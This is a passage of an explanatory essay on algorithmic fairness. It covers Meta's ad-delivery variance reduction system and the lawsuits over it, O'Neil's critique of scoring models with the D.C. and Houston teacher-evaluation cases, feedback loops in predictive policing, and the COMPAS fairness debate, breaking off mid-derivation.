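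The system bids using the ad's overall variance and a numerical summary of the content and ads the person has interacted with. It is not given the person's sex or race. Meta acknowledges that these summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, and the system could hardly work if they didn't. It therefore corrects the skew using proxies much like those that may have caused it. Separate controllers handle gender and race, and a set of rules combines their decisions when an impression would reduce the variance for one but increase it for the other.

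VRS is designed to reduce a gap in ad delivery whatever its cause, so Meta does not have to determine whether clicks, prices or the platform's predictions produced it, which earlier researchers had struggled to do. VRS also does not account for whether one group is more interested in the ad. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this by arguing that the advertiser's targeting determines who is suitable, since Meta has already removed targeting options such as age and gender.

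That defence is reasonable for housing, where most adults need a home and an advertiser can't easily claim that one race is better qualified to rent. It is weaker when the targeting is uneven. If a landlord targets a 15-mile circle around a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and VRS will adjust delivery toward that mix.

### Targets and reported results

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on the share of housing ads that had to stay within the variance limits, which they called coverage. By the end of that year, 91.7% of the larger ads had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% by estimated race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Lower targets applied at first. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed Meta's compliance, and its reports provide the early figures below.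 The latest figures come from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August of that year.

| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Initial target | First reported result | Full target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
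| Variance by estimated race at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. It also met the slightly lower full targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Even so, about one in seven of the larger ads had a variance by race above 10% in 2024.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for its work, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same percentages. It also tested Meta's methods on artificial data it had built, where coverage depended partly on the 50% threshold for assigning race. Guidehouse considered that threshold reasonable. It checked Meta's calculations carefully but did not buy ads to see whether the totals were right.

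### An outside test

In their 2025 study, Imana and colleagues bought ads and ran each one twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without the label. An unlabelled housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product instead. They chose ads whose delivery was likely to be skewed without VRS, so that any correction would be visible.

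Each audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The two copies targeted separate audiences so they wouldn't compete with each other. Testing six ads separately for race and gender, three times each, produced 36 pairs.

Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

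The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads with VRS on. This is somewhat circular, since those ads are bound to fall close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Meta could match to an account. By that measure, the audiences were 43% Black and 45% male, almost the same as the 42% and 45% they had estimated. So the reduction in racial skew looks real, and it is better evidence that VRS works than the official reviews are.

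But the ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same $20, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more.

For the hair product, the researchers looked at each group separately. VRS was meant to shift impressions away from Black users and women, who otherwise received most of them. In four of six comparisons, the ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, reach fell substantially in one group without a matching gain in the other. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, because the gap closes without making anyone better off.

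Meta had written that multipliers "do not necessarily change how much advertisers pay", because the price also depends on the competing ads. That is compatible with the higher costs, because a boosted ad wins some slots that other advertisers value more. Its average price will therefore probably rise even if Meta doesn't charge for the multiplier directly.

VRS may not account for the whole increase. Meta also tries to remove information about protected traits from the software that predicts clicks on housing, job and credit ads. Labeling an ad as housing may therefore make those predictions less accurate as well as turn on VRS, and the test could not separate the two effects. The copies also faced different competitors, and $20 campaigns may not behave like large ones.

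Meta had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend VRS beyond housing, and it later applied the system to job and credit ads, although the settlement did not require this. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by relabelling the hair-product ad. With the housing label, 43–44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, 55–60% did, close to the 60–65% without any label, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrected skews much less where no agreed target applied.

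### Weaknesses in the settlement's terms

The 2025 study also found three ways Meta could meet its targets without giving more people a fair chance to see an ad.

One problem is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. Suppose the eligible ratio is 50/50 and Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. The variance is zero, even though the ad has reached 100 men and only one woman. Counting the people reached in each group would fix this.

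The targets also give every ad with enough impressions the same weight, whether it had 2,000 or two million. Meta could in principle correct the small ads and leave the largest ones alone. The researchers analyzed about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which together had 1.3 billion impressions. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions.

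The researchers did not claim that Meta had done this, and political ads are only a stand-in for housing ads. Guidehouse's figures provide a little evidence against it, because coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all those with at least 300. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is still small, so the largest campaigns could have a problem that these figures don't show. Setting separate targets for small, medium and large ads would resolve the question.

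Third, the terms do not prevent levelling down. Meta could meet the targets while showing housing ads to fewer people in every group. The researchers recommend requiring that a corrected ad receive at least as many impressions as it would without correction.

### Splitting the budget

To find out whether a fairer audience has to cost more, Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign using VRS.

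In most of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group and cost less per person. The method is also easier to explain to an advertiser than a multiplier chosen by machine learning. It does not guarantee an even audience, because $5 may buy more impressions in one group than in another.

The result shows that VRS costs more than it needs to, but not that fairness adds no cost. The state agency described earlier paid more per impression when it split its budget between men and women than in an uncorrected campaign.

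Most advertisers could not split a housing ad this way themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience and Meta does not let them target housing ads by gender. Meta would have to split the ad for them by assigning each user to an estimated racial group. VRS was designed to avoid that by using race only in totals. Openly dividing users by race, even to treat them equally, could also invite a claim of disparate treatment. Meta might find a cheaper version of VRS easier to defend.

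Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had brought several cases against Meta, told ProPublica in 2022 that removing algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will", not feasibility. The test of VRS largely supports this for housing ads, since within a few months of agreeing to build a system that reduced racial skew, Meta had done so.

### The end of court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the judge approved the settlement. The agreement did not renew automatically, though the two sides could ask the court to change its terms. It is unclear whether they did so, or whether Meta still runs VRS.

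If the agreement ended on schedule, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to outside review. The government had also promised not to sue Meta over related housing claims while the agreement lasted. It could now sue over newer conduct, but the Trump administration's opposition to disparate impact claims makes that unlikely. The promise never bound private groups or state officials. The most important recent US case concerns ads that the settlement did not cover.

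### Allegations and findings

Settlements and early rulings do not prove discrimination. By late 2025, no court in the main US cases against Meta had decided whether the company discriminated, although two European equality bodies had.

| Case | Ads | Outcome | Finding of discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights groups, 2019 | Housing, jobs, credit | Settlement | No |
| US Justice Department, 2022 | Housing | Settlement | No |
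| *Liapes v. Facebook*, California, 2023 | Insurance | Appeals court revived the case | No |
| *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, Washington, D.C., 2025 | Colleges | Judge let the case proceed | No |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, 2025 | Jobs | Ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary | Yes |
| Défenseur des droits, France, 2025 | Jobs | Recommended changes | Yes |

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta in February 2025, relying on the study of college ads described in the previous section. In its *Complaint* (2025), the group alleges that Meta shows ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users. It argues that Facebook and Instagram are public accommodations, meaning businesses that must serve everyone equally, and that personalised ads are part of their service. The group therefore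 argues that Meta gives Black users a worse service because of their race, in violation of the D.C. Human Rights Act.

The group also claims that Meta deceived its users. Meta tells people that it picks ads for their relevance and value, and the complaint calls this misleading if race or a proxy for race affects the choice. The complaint also says that a tracking tool Meta provides to other websites recorded clicks about students' ethnicity on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam. If true, this would show that Meta could have received direct information about race, but not that it used the information to deliver ads.

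Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the group had not identified specific consumers it could represent, shown intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact, or identified any misleading statement. Meta also pointed out that the complaint gave no figures for how many Black users in Washington had seen the ads or been harmed by them.

Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissal on 24 July 2025. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that the group could sue on behalf of Black Facebook and Instagram users in Washington, and that the complaint had linked a specific practice, the delivery software, to a specific disparity. Because a judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, the group still has to prove that the skew exists among users in Washington.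 The order does not examine whether Meta could justify the skew.

The judge said the complaint made an "archetypal allegation" under the Human Rights Act. Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, overstates this in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* as a holding that the conduct was "archetypal" discrimination.

### Whether Section 230 protects delivery

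Meta's broadest defence was Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's content. Meta argued that the colleges wrote the ads, so holding it liable for showing them would treat it as the publisher of someone else's content. If courts accepted this argument, most state-law claims about ad delivery would fail, however strong the evidence that delivery was skewed.

Judge Williams held that the immunity covers only harm that originates in the other party's content. Nothing in a college's ad was unlawful, and the complaint would be the same whatever the ad said. The alleged harm came from Meta's choice of who saw the ad. She also considered the reply that there would be nothing to steer without the ads, but found this connection too weak to trigger the immunity.

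The AdFisher researchers and their legal co-authors took a similar position in 2018, arguing that a platform should lose its protection if its own software learned to favour one sex. But the order is only a preliminary ruling by a trial court, which noted that the District's highest court had not decided the point.

The California ruling carries more authority because it came from an appeals court. Samantha Liapes claimed that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The trial court dismissed her case, but the appeals court reversed the dismissal in September 2023. California's civil rights law required her to allege intentional discrimination, and the court held that she had done so adequately because Facebook's tools and delivery software explicitly used age and gender.

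The California court rejected Facebook's Section 230 defense on different grounds. It reasoned that Facebook had helped to create the unlawful part of the ads by designing tools that sorted their audiences by age and gender, so the content was partly its own. That argument is strongest when a platform lets advertisers target people by a protected trait. The Washington judge's reasoning also covers cases where an advertiser targets everyone but the platform shows the ad to a skewed audience.

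### The defence of relevance

If the Washington case reaches trial, Meta will probably argue that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. Brody answers with the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Henderson v. United States*, about segregated railway dining cars. The railway had reserved few seats for Black passengers and justified this by citing low demand. The court ruled that low average demand did not justify refusing a seat to a particular passenger. By the same reasoning, Meta could not deny a Black user an ad for a public college because other Black users had seldom clicked on one.

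The comparison is strong in that both cases involve judging a person by the average behaviour of a racial group. It is weaker in that a passenger who is refused a seat has asked for one and knows about the refusal, while a Facebook user has not asked for any particular ad and can still look up the college. A court would have to decide whether missing information one did not request is serious enough to count as unequal service.

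*Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* had not reached that stage by November 2025, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed it as ongoing.

The Dutch institute went further than the American courts because Meta's subsidiary had to explain the skew as soon as test ads had shown one. In the United States, too, a plaintiff must show a disparity before the company has to justify it, but a lawsuit can take years to get that far. The European decisions have less force, however, because the Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding and the French watchdog can recommend changes but cannot fine a company that refuses.

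## O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction and the scoring of teachers

A person who misses an ad may never know it, but a low score can cost someone a job, a loan or years in prison. Scores of this kind are the main subject of *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who left a university post for a hedge fund and then left finance after the crash of 2008. A model, as she uses the word, is any simplified picture of a process that helps someone predict or decide. It can be a computer program or just a habit of thought. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

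1. Whoever builds a model chooses what to measure and what counts as success, so every model reflects its builder's opinions and leaves something out.
2. If a model is opaque, the people it scores can't find its mistakes or contest them.
3. If many institutions use it, one mistake affects thousands of people, who can't escape it by trying another employer or lender.
4. If it costs people work, credit or freedom, those mistakes do serious damage.
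5. If nobody checks its decisions against what happens afterwards, the mistakes continue, and the decisions may even create evidence that seems to confirm them.
6. A model that combines opacity, scale and damage is therefore unfair to the people it scores, and it tends to get worse when nobody corrects it.

O'Neil contrasts such models with the statistics that baseball teams use. Those statistics are public and describe the game itself, and teams can check their predictions against new results every day. An employer that screens applicants by their credit scores has none of these advantages, and never learns how many good workers it turned away. A good worker who falls behind on bills gets a lower score, then has more trouble finding work and falls further behind.

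Her other examples include software that schedules shop staff to close late and open early the next morning, the U.S. News college rankings, and questionnaires used, like the COMPAS risk score, to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. She also describes for-profit colleges that aimed ads at poor people, whereas later tests of Facebook's college ads examined race and how the platform delivered the ads. She argues that such businesses treat revenue as proof that their software works, so a college that signs up more students considers its software a success whether or not the students benefit.

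### The firing of Sarah Wysocki

The book opens with a case from the public schools of Washington, D.C. In 2009 the schools' chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced IMPACT, a system that gave every teacher a yearly score. Teachers could lose their jobs for low scores or earn bonuses for high ones. At the end of the 2010–11 school year the district fired 206 teachers. One of them was Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School.

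Turque (2012), in *'Creative ... motivating' and fired*, reported that an assistant principal had praised Sarah Wysocki's lessons in May 2011 and urged her to share her methods with colleagues. Two months later the district dismissed her because her pupils' reading and maths scores had not grown as much as a statistical model predicted.

Wysocki suspected that the previous year's scores were wrong. Many of her pupils came from Barnard Elementary School, where 29% had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district average. Yet she found that many of them struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later reported high numbers of erased answers on tests at 41 schools in the district, including Barnard. If teachers there had corrected pupils' answers, those pupils would have appeared to get worse in her class even if she had taught them well.

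Jason Kamras, a district official, called the erasures "suggestive" but not conclusive, and said the district had treated Wysocki fairly. Nobody has shown that cheating caused her low score. She found a new job within days in an affluent Virginia school district. O'Neil concludes that a poor school lost a good teacher to a rich one.

In a letter about the article, Kate Walsh, president of the National Council on Teacher Quality, wrote that one story does not discredit a whole system. She added that Wysocki's principal could have asked the district to waive the dismissal and apparently had not. This option weakens O'Neil's claim that nobody can appeal against such a model, though it is a limited form of appeal because the teacher must rely on her principal to request it.

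The formula also complicates the story. For teachers like Wysocki, according to Dee and Wyckoff (2017), in *A Lasting Impact*, the district combined four marks, each between 1 and 4:

IMPACT score = 100 × (0.50 × value-added + 0.35 × classroom observations + 0.10 × contribution to the school + 0.05 × whole school's value-added)

The district dismissed anyone who scored below 175. A score from 175 to 249 counted as "minimally effective" and led to dismissal only after two consecutive years. A teacher with the lowest possible value-added mark, 1, and a 3 for everything else would score 200, so a teacher with good observations would be dismissed only after a second such year or if other marks were weak. O'Neil does not mention the two-year rule, which accounted for roughly 140 of the dismissals in 2011.

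She also writes as though value-added scores led to the firing of all 206 teachers. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) reports that about 83% of the district's general-education teachers had no individual value-added score, because the model covered only reading and maths in grades 4 to 8. Those teachers were scored mostly on classroom observations. In the first round of firings, in 2010, 26 of the 165 dismissed teachers had value-added scores, according to The Hechinger Report. That is 16%, about the same as their share of the workforce, so the case against value-added scores applies to a minority of the firings.

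### How a value-added score works

A value-added score estimates how much a teacher raised pupils' test results compared with what an average teacher would have achieved. The method, in simplified form, has three steps:

1. A statistician uses data from the whole district to predict each pupil's score from earlier scores, and sometimes from background facts such as a disability.
2. The statistician subtracts the prediction from the actual score. A pupil with a prediction of 60 who scores 57 counts as −3.
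3. The average of these differences across a class is the teacher's value-added.

The difficulty is that pupils do better or worse than predicted for many reasons besides their teacher, such as illness, trouble at home or lucky guesses. Suppose these other influences typically move a pupil's result by 10 points (the standard deviation). In a class of 25 they partly cancel out, but chance still moves the average by about 10/√25, or 2 points. Now suppose that teachers' true effects vary by only 1.5 points. The share of the variation in scores that reflects teaching is then

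1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 2.25 / 6.25 = 36%

The other 64% is luck. A teacher who scores 2.5 points below average has done worse than about 84% of her colleagues. But if both teaching and luck follow a bell curve, the best estimate of her true effect is only 0.9 points below average, and she has a 23% chance of being better than average.

Averaging three years of results would raise the share that reflects teaching to 63%, but it would not remove errors that recur every year. If the model regularly expects too much of pupils with disabilities, for example, their teachers will look weak however long the district collects data.

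The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014) supports much of this criticism. The association warns that the scores have large margins of error, that rankings based on them are unstable, and that a teacher's score may reflect influences the model leaves out. It also reports that most studies attribute 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers. It explicitly denies that this range means teachers have little effect, though people often quote it that way. In the example above, teachers account for about 2% of the variation among pupils, yet replacing an average teacher with one who is 1.5 points better would raise the whole class's scores by 1.5 points.

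O'Neil calls it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher on 25 or 30 pupils. This goes too far, because a score that is 36% signal still contains some information. In a few studies, schools assigned teachers to classes at random, and teachers with higher earlier scores tended to produce larger gains. The correlations were generally below 0.5, consistent with the correlation of 0.36 between two years of a teacher's scores in the example. But these studies took place in districts where little depended on the scores, and teachers may behave differently when their jobs are at risk. The American Statistical Association asked that every score come with a measure of its precision, without endorsing or condemning particular uses of the models.

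Calculation errors add to the statistical noise. *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (Ujifusa, 2014) reports that the district admitted its contractor, Mathematica Policy Research, had miscalculated scores for 2012–13. Of the 440 teachers with value-added scores, 22 received too low a rating and 22 too high a rating. The district had fired one teacher because of the errors and was trying to reinstate that person.

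### Evidence that the D.C. system helped pupils

In a 2013 paper, the economists Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff tested whether the threat of dismissal worked. They compared teachers who scored just under 250, and so faced dismissal if they did not improve within a year, with those who scored just over 250. The two groups should otherwise be similar, since a difference of a point or two is mostly luck.

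The threat had no detectable effect in IMPACT's first year, perhaps because teachers doubted that the policy would last. In the second year, the share of teachers near the threshold who left rose from about 20% to 30%. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations more than teachers just above the threshold. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal programme that reviews education research, found that the paper lacked the information needed to meet its standards. Dee and Wyckoff (2015) later published the study in a journal.

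The pupils' results are more persuasive evidence for IMPACT than the teachers' improvement, which a critic could object was only on IMPACT's own scale. In their 2017 article, Dee and Wyckoff compare the year-to-year change in test scores in grades where a teacher had left with the change in grades where none had. After a low-rated teacher left, pupils' scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations in maths and 0.14 in reading. The maths gain was equivalent to between a third and two-thirds of a year of learning. Across all departures, including those of good teachers, the gains were 0.08 in maths and 0.05 in reading.

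More than 90% of the low-rated teachers who left had worked in high-poverty schools. Pupils there did better after these departures, which is evidence against O'Neil's suggestion that the system mainly drove good teachers out of poor schools. The comparison also partly answers her complaint that the district never learned whether its firings were right, since the district could learn this about the policy as a whole, though not about any one teacher. The results cover only tested subjects and grades, and Dee and Wyckoff accept that any such system will make some "objectionable mistakes".

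In the earlier example, suppose a district dismisses the lowest-scoring 5% of teachers on value-added alone. Their true effects would average about 1.9 points below normal, so pupils would gain if average teachers replaced them. But about one in fifteen of the dismissed teachers would be better than average. Wysocki may have been one of these, so the district could have been wrong to fire her even if the policy helped pupils on average.

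### Secret scores in Houston

In 2014, the Houston teachers' union and several teachers sued the school district in a case that raised the question of whether its opaque scoring of teachers was constitutional. The district bought its value-added scores from the software company SAS, which kept its program secret even from the district. In 2012, the district had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

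Teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the program than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the results. The district also would not promptly correct a known mistake. It said that changing one teacher's data would mean paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might alter everyone else's score.

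The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compares the teachers' case with an earlier one, in which the government fired two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court overturned those firings because the controllers could not have the samples retested. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers had a similar claim, because the Constitution requires a public employer to give a dismissed teacher enough detail to find any error, and a secret formula prevents this. He added that a district could not rely on a secret formula to fire people, though SAS was free to keep its formula secret.

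The district won on the other three claims. Judge Smith held that the policy was not too vague and did not violate equal protection. He also rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for firing anyone, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that there was "pretty good evidence" linking a teacher's score to that teacher's effect on test results. The opinion therefore strongly supports O'Neil's objection to secrecy but offers little support for her objection to noisy measurement.

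The opinion was not a final judgment, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge the score, according to the American Federation of Teachers.

### Two districts with equal crime

O'Neil uses "feedback loop" for two different problems. The first, she argues, is that the D.C. schools never found out which firings were mistakes, so the model was never corrected. The second is the self-reinforcing loop already described for ads. Predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, is a clearer example of this loop than teacher scoring.

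Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse the problem mathematically. For example, two districts might have the same amount of crime, but District A has 60 crimes on record and District B has 40 because police patrolled A more heavily in the past. Each day the software divides 100 patrols between the districts in proportion to their recorded crimes, and each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime.

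| Start of day | Records, A | Records, B | Patrols, A | Patrols, B | New crimes found, A | New crimes found, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| 101 | 660 | 440 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 4 |

After 100 days the police have eleven times as much data, but their estimate of crime in A and B is no more accurate. The records still suggest that A has one and a half times as much crime as B, and each day's patrols seem to confirm it. In practice the split would vary by chance, but nothing would push it towards 50/50.

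The outcome is worse when the districts' crime rates differ slightly. If patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, an accurate system would send about 52% of patrols to the second. Ensign and colleagues prove that their model eventually sends all of them there. The proof does not establish how long this takes, and it could be very slow. Suppose the software starts with an even split and resets the patrols every six months using only the latest six months of records. The ratio of patrols in the second district to patrols in the first would grow by a factor of 1.1 each time, and the second district would take about 12 years to reach 90% of the patrols.

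Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can call the police even where there are no patrols. But the loop persists as long as the software also learns from what patrols discover.

The paper's remedy is for the software to discard some of the discovered crimes, and to discard a larger share in districts that police patrol more often. In the table, A receives 60% of the patrols, so the software drops 60% of the 6 crimes they find there and keeps 2.4. B receives 40%, so the software drops 40% of the 4 crimes found there and also keeps 2.4. The two districts now add equal numbers to the records, which move towards the truth over time. This works only if patrols find crime at a rate that matches the true one.

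### Drug arrests in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) provides the best-known evidence from real police records. It compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and the city's population. By that estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But two areas, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places.

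Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading seller of such software. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. They also ran a simulation that assumed extra patrols would discover 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The algorithm estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime occurred in those places.

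No police force had acted on these predictions. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company left drug crime out of its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that other crime records are biased too, since people in some neighbourhoods call the police more readily than people in others. She had chosen drug crime because she could compare the records with the health survey. This is a fair defence of the general argument, but we can't infer from the gap for drug crime in Oakland how large it would be for burglary.

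Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, studied predictive policing software in actual use through a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received a map of places to patrol, made by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random. The maps focused on burglary and car crime and were based on crimes that victims had reported.

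The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the areas and days when analysts did. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas the algorithm chose, but so many more crimes occurred there that the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that the trial could show only that the algorithm had not measurably changed the racial make-up of arrests, not whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The trial also could not show much about feedback loops, because the algorithm and the analysts were used in the same divisions on alternating days and their results went into the same records.

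### Models and the people they replace

The Los Angeles trial compared a model with the people who would otherwise decide. O'Neil seldom makes this comparison, and that is the most serious gap in her book, because a biased or noisy score may still be an improvement if the human judgement it replaces is worse. Before systems like IMPACT, for example, principals visited classrooms briefly and rated nearly every teacher satisfactory. That protected good teachers like Wysocki, but it also left pupils with teachers who could not teach.

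O'Neil describes racism as a careless predictive model in people's heads, and she concedes that sentencing models are "by many measures" an improvement because they make sentences more consistent and less dependent on a judge's mood. But she considers one such questionnaire unjust because it asks about a prisoner's friends, family and neighbourhood, which a court would not normally allow as evidence. If she is right, better predictions alone would not justify using it.

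She also argues that a person is easier to challenge than a formula. In 1997 a psychologist told a Texas jury that a murderer, Duane Buck, was more likely to be dangerous in future because he was Black. The court's transcript recorded his testimony, and the state's attorney general later objected to similar testimony in seven cases. But being able to challenge the evidence did not guarantee a better result. Six of the prisoners received new hearings but were sentenced to death again, and Buck still had no new hearing when O'Neil wrote.

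O'Neil also argues that rich people still get personal attention, such as interviews at expensive schools and law firms, while machines assess poor people. This shows that people value personal attention, but not that it is more accurate, since interviewers at a law firm can be as biased as any formula.

Reviewers have also questioned the definition. According to Loyola University Chicago's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the definition "does not offer much insight", and the word "weapons" misleads because most of the damage is accidental. Collins (2017), in *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, lists O'Neil's criteria as opacity, unfairness and scale, but her own summary has "damage" instead of unfairness. These differ, because firing a bad teacher damages that teacher but may be fair. O'Neil is also flexible about scale, counting some small models because they might grow.

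The definition works better as a list of things to check than as a test of whether a model is harmful. O'Neil has since used it that way through O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm she founded that companies hire to examine their own systems. An auditor with inside access can see records that Wysocki and the teachers in Houston could not, and can compare a model's errors with those of the people it replaced. But the company pays for the audit, much as Meta paid for the reviews of its ad system, and can limit what the auditor examines.

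## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between measures of fairness

O'Neil objected to questionnaires that estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called equivant. In May 2016, a few months before O'Neil's book came out, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. The same data supported both claims, and researchers soon proved that a score can almost never satisfy both sides' measures of fairness at once.

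ProPublica reported that COMPAS draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these questions assess what help a person needs and do not affect the risk score. The software scores each person from 1 to 10 on each of several risks, such as committing any new offence or a violent one. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

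*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reproduces Northpointe's outline of the violence score, a weighted sum of five items: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance (such as breaking the terms of probation), and education and work. Northpointe keeps the weights secret. Race is not one of the items, but some questions could act as proxies for it, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

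ProPublica found that US courts use risk scores at every stage, from setting bail onwards. The statistician Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that Pennsylvania and Virginia let judges consider the scores in sentencing if the sentence stays within the normal guidelines. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

### What ProPublica counted in Broward County

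ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records up to 1 April 2016. A check of 400 cases suggested that about 4% of the matches were wrong.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. It excluded people with less than two years of records, leaving 7,214 people. It treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

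| Rating and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |

Three measures of fairness come from these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those who did not reoffend, the share rated higher risk | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
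| False negative rate (FNR) | Of those who reoffended, the share rated low risk | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of those rated higher risk, the share who reoffended | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than their Black counterparts to have been rated low risk. Some critics thought it unfair to count medium scores as higher risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

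Northpointe cited the third row, which shows that a higher-risk rating was correct about as often for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica had reported this itself. Northpointe also objected that one of ProPublica's analyses made COMPAS look less accurate by including people with under two years of records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the method used in that analysis takes time into account.

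Other defenders of COMPAS relied on calibration. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. For a score of 7, the fraction to compare is

people in the group who scored 7 and reoffended / people in the group who scored 7

Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants. A calibrated score can still have different positive predictive values (PPVs) for two groups, because PPV is calculated over everyone who scored 5 or more. If one group has a larger share of 9s and 10s among those scores, its PPV will usually be higher.

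### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group in which a share p reoffends. The score catches a share 1 − FNR of these people, so correct higher-risk ratings make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Mistaken ones make up (1 − p) × FPR. Since PPV is the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, the ratio of mistaken to correct ratings must be (1 − PPV)/PPV:

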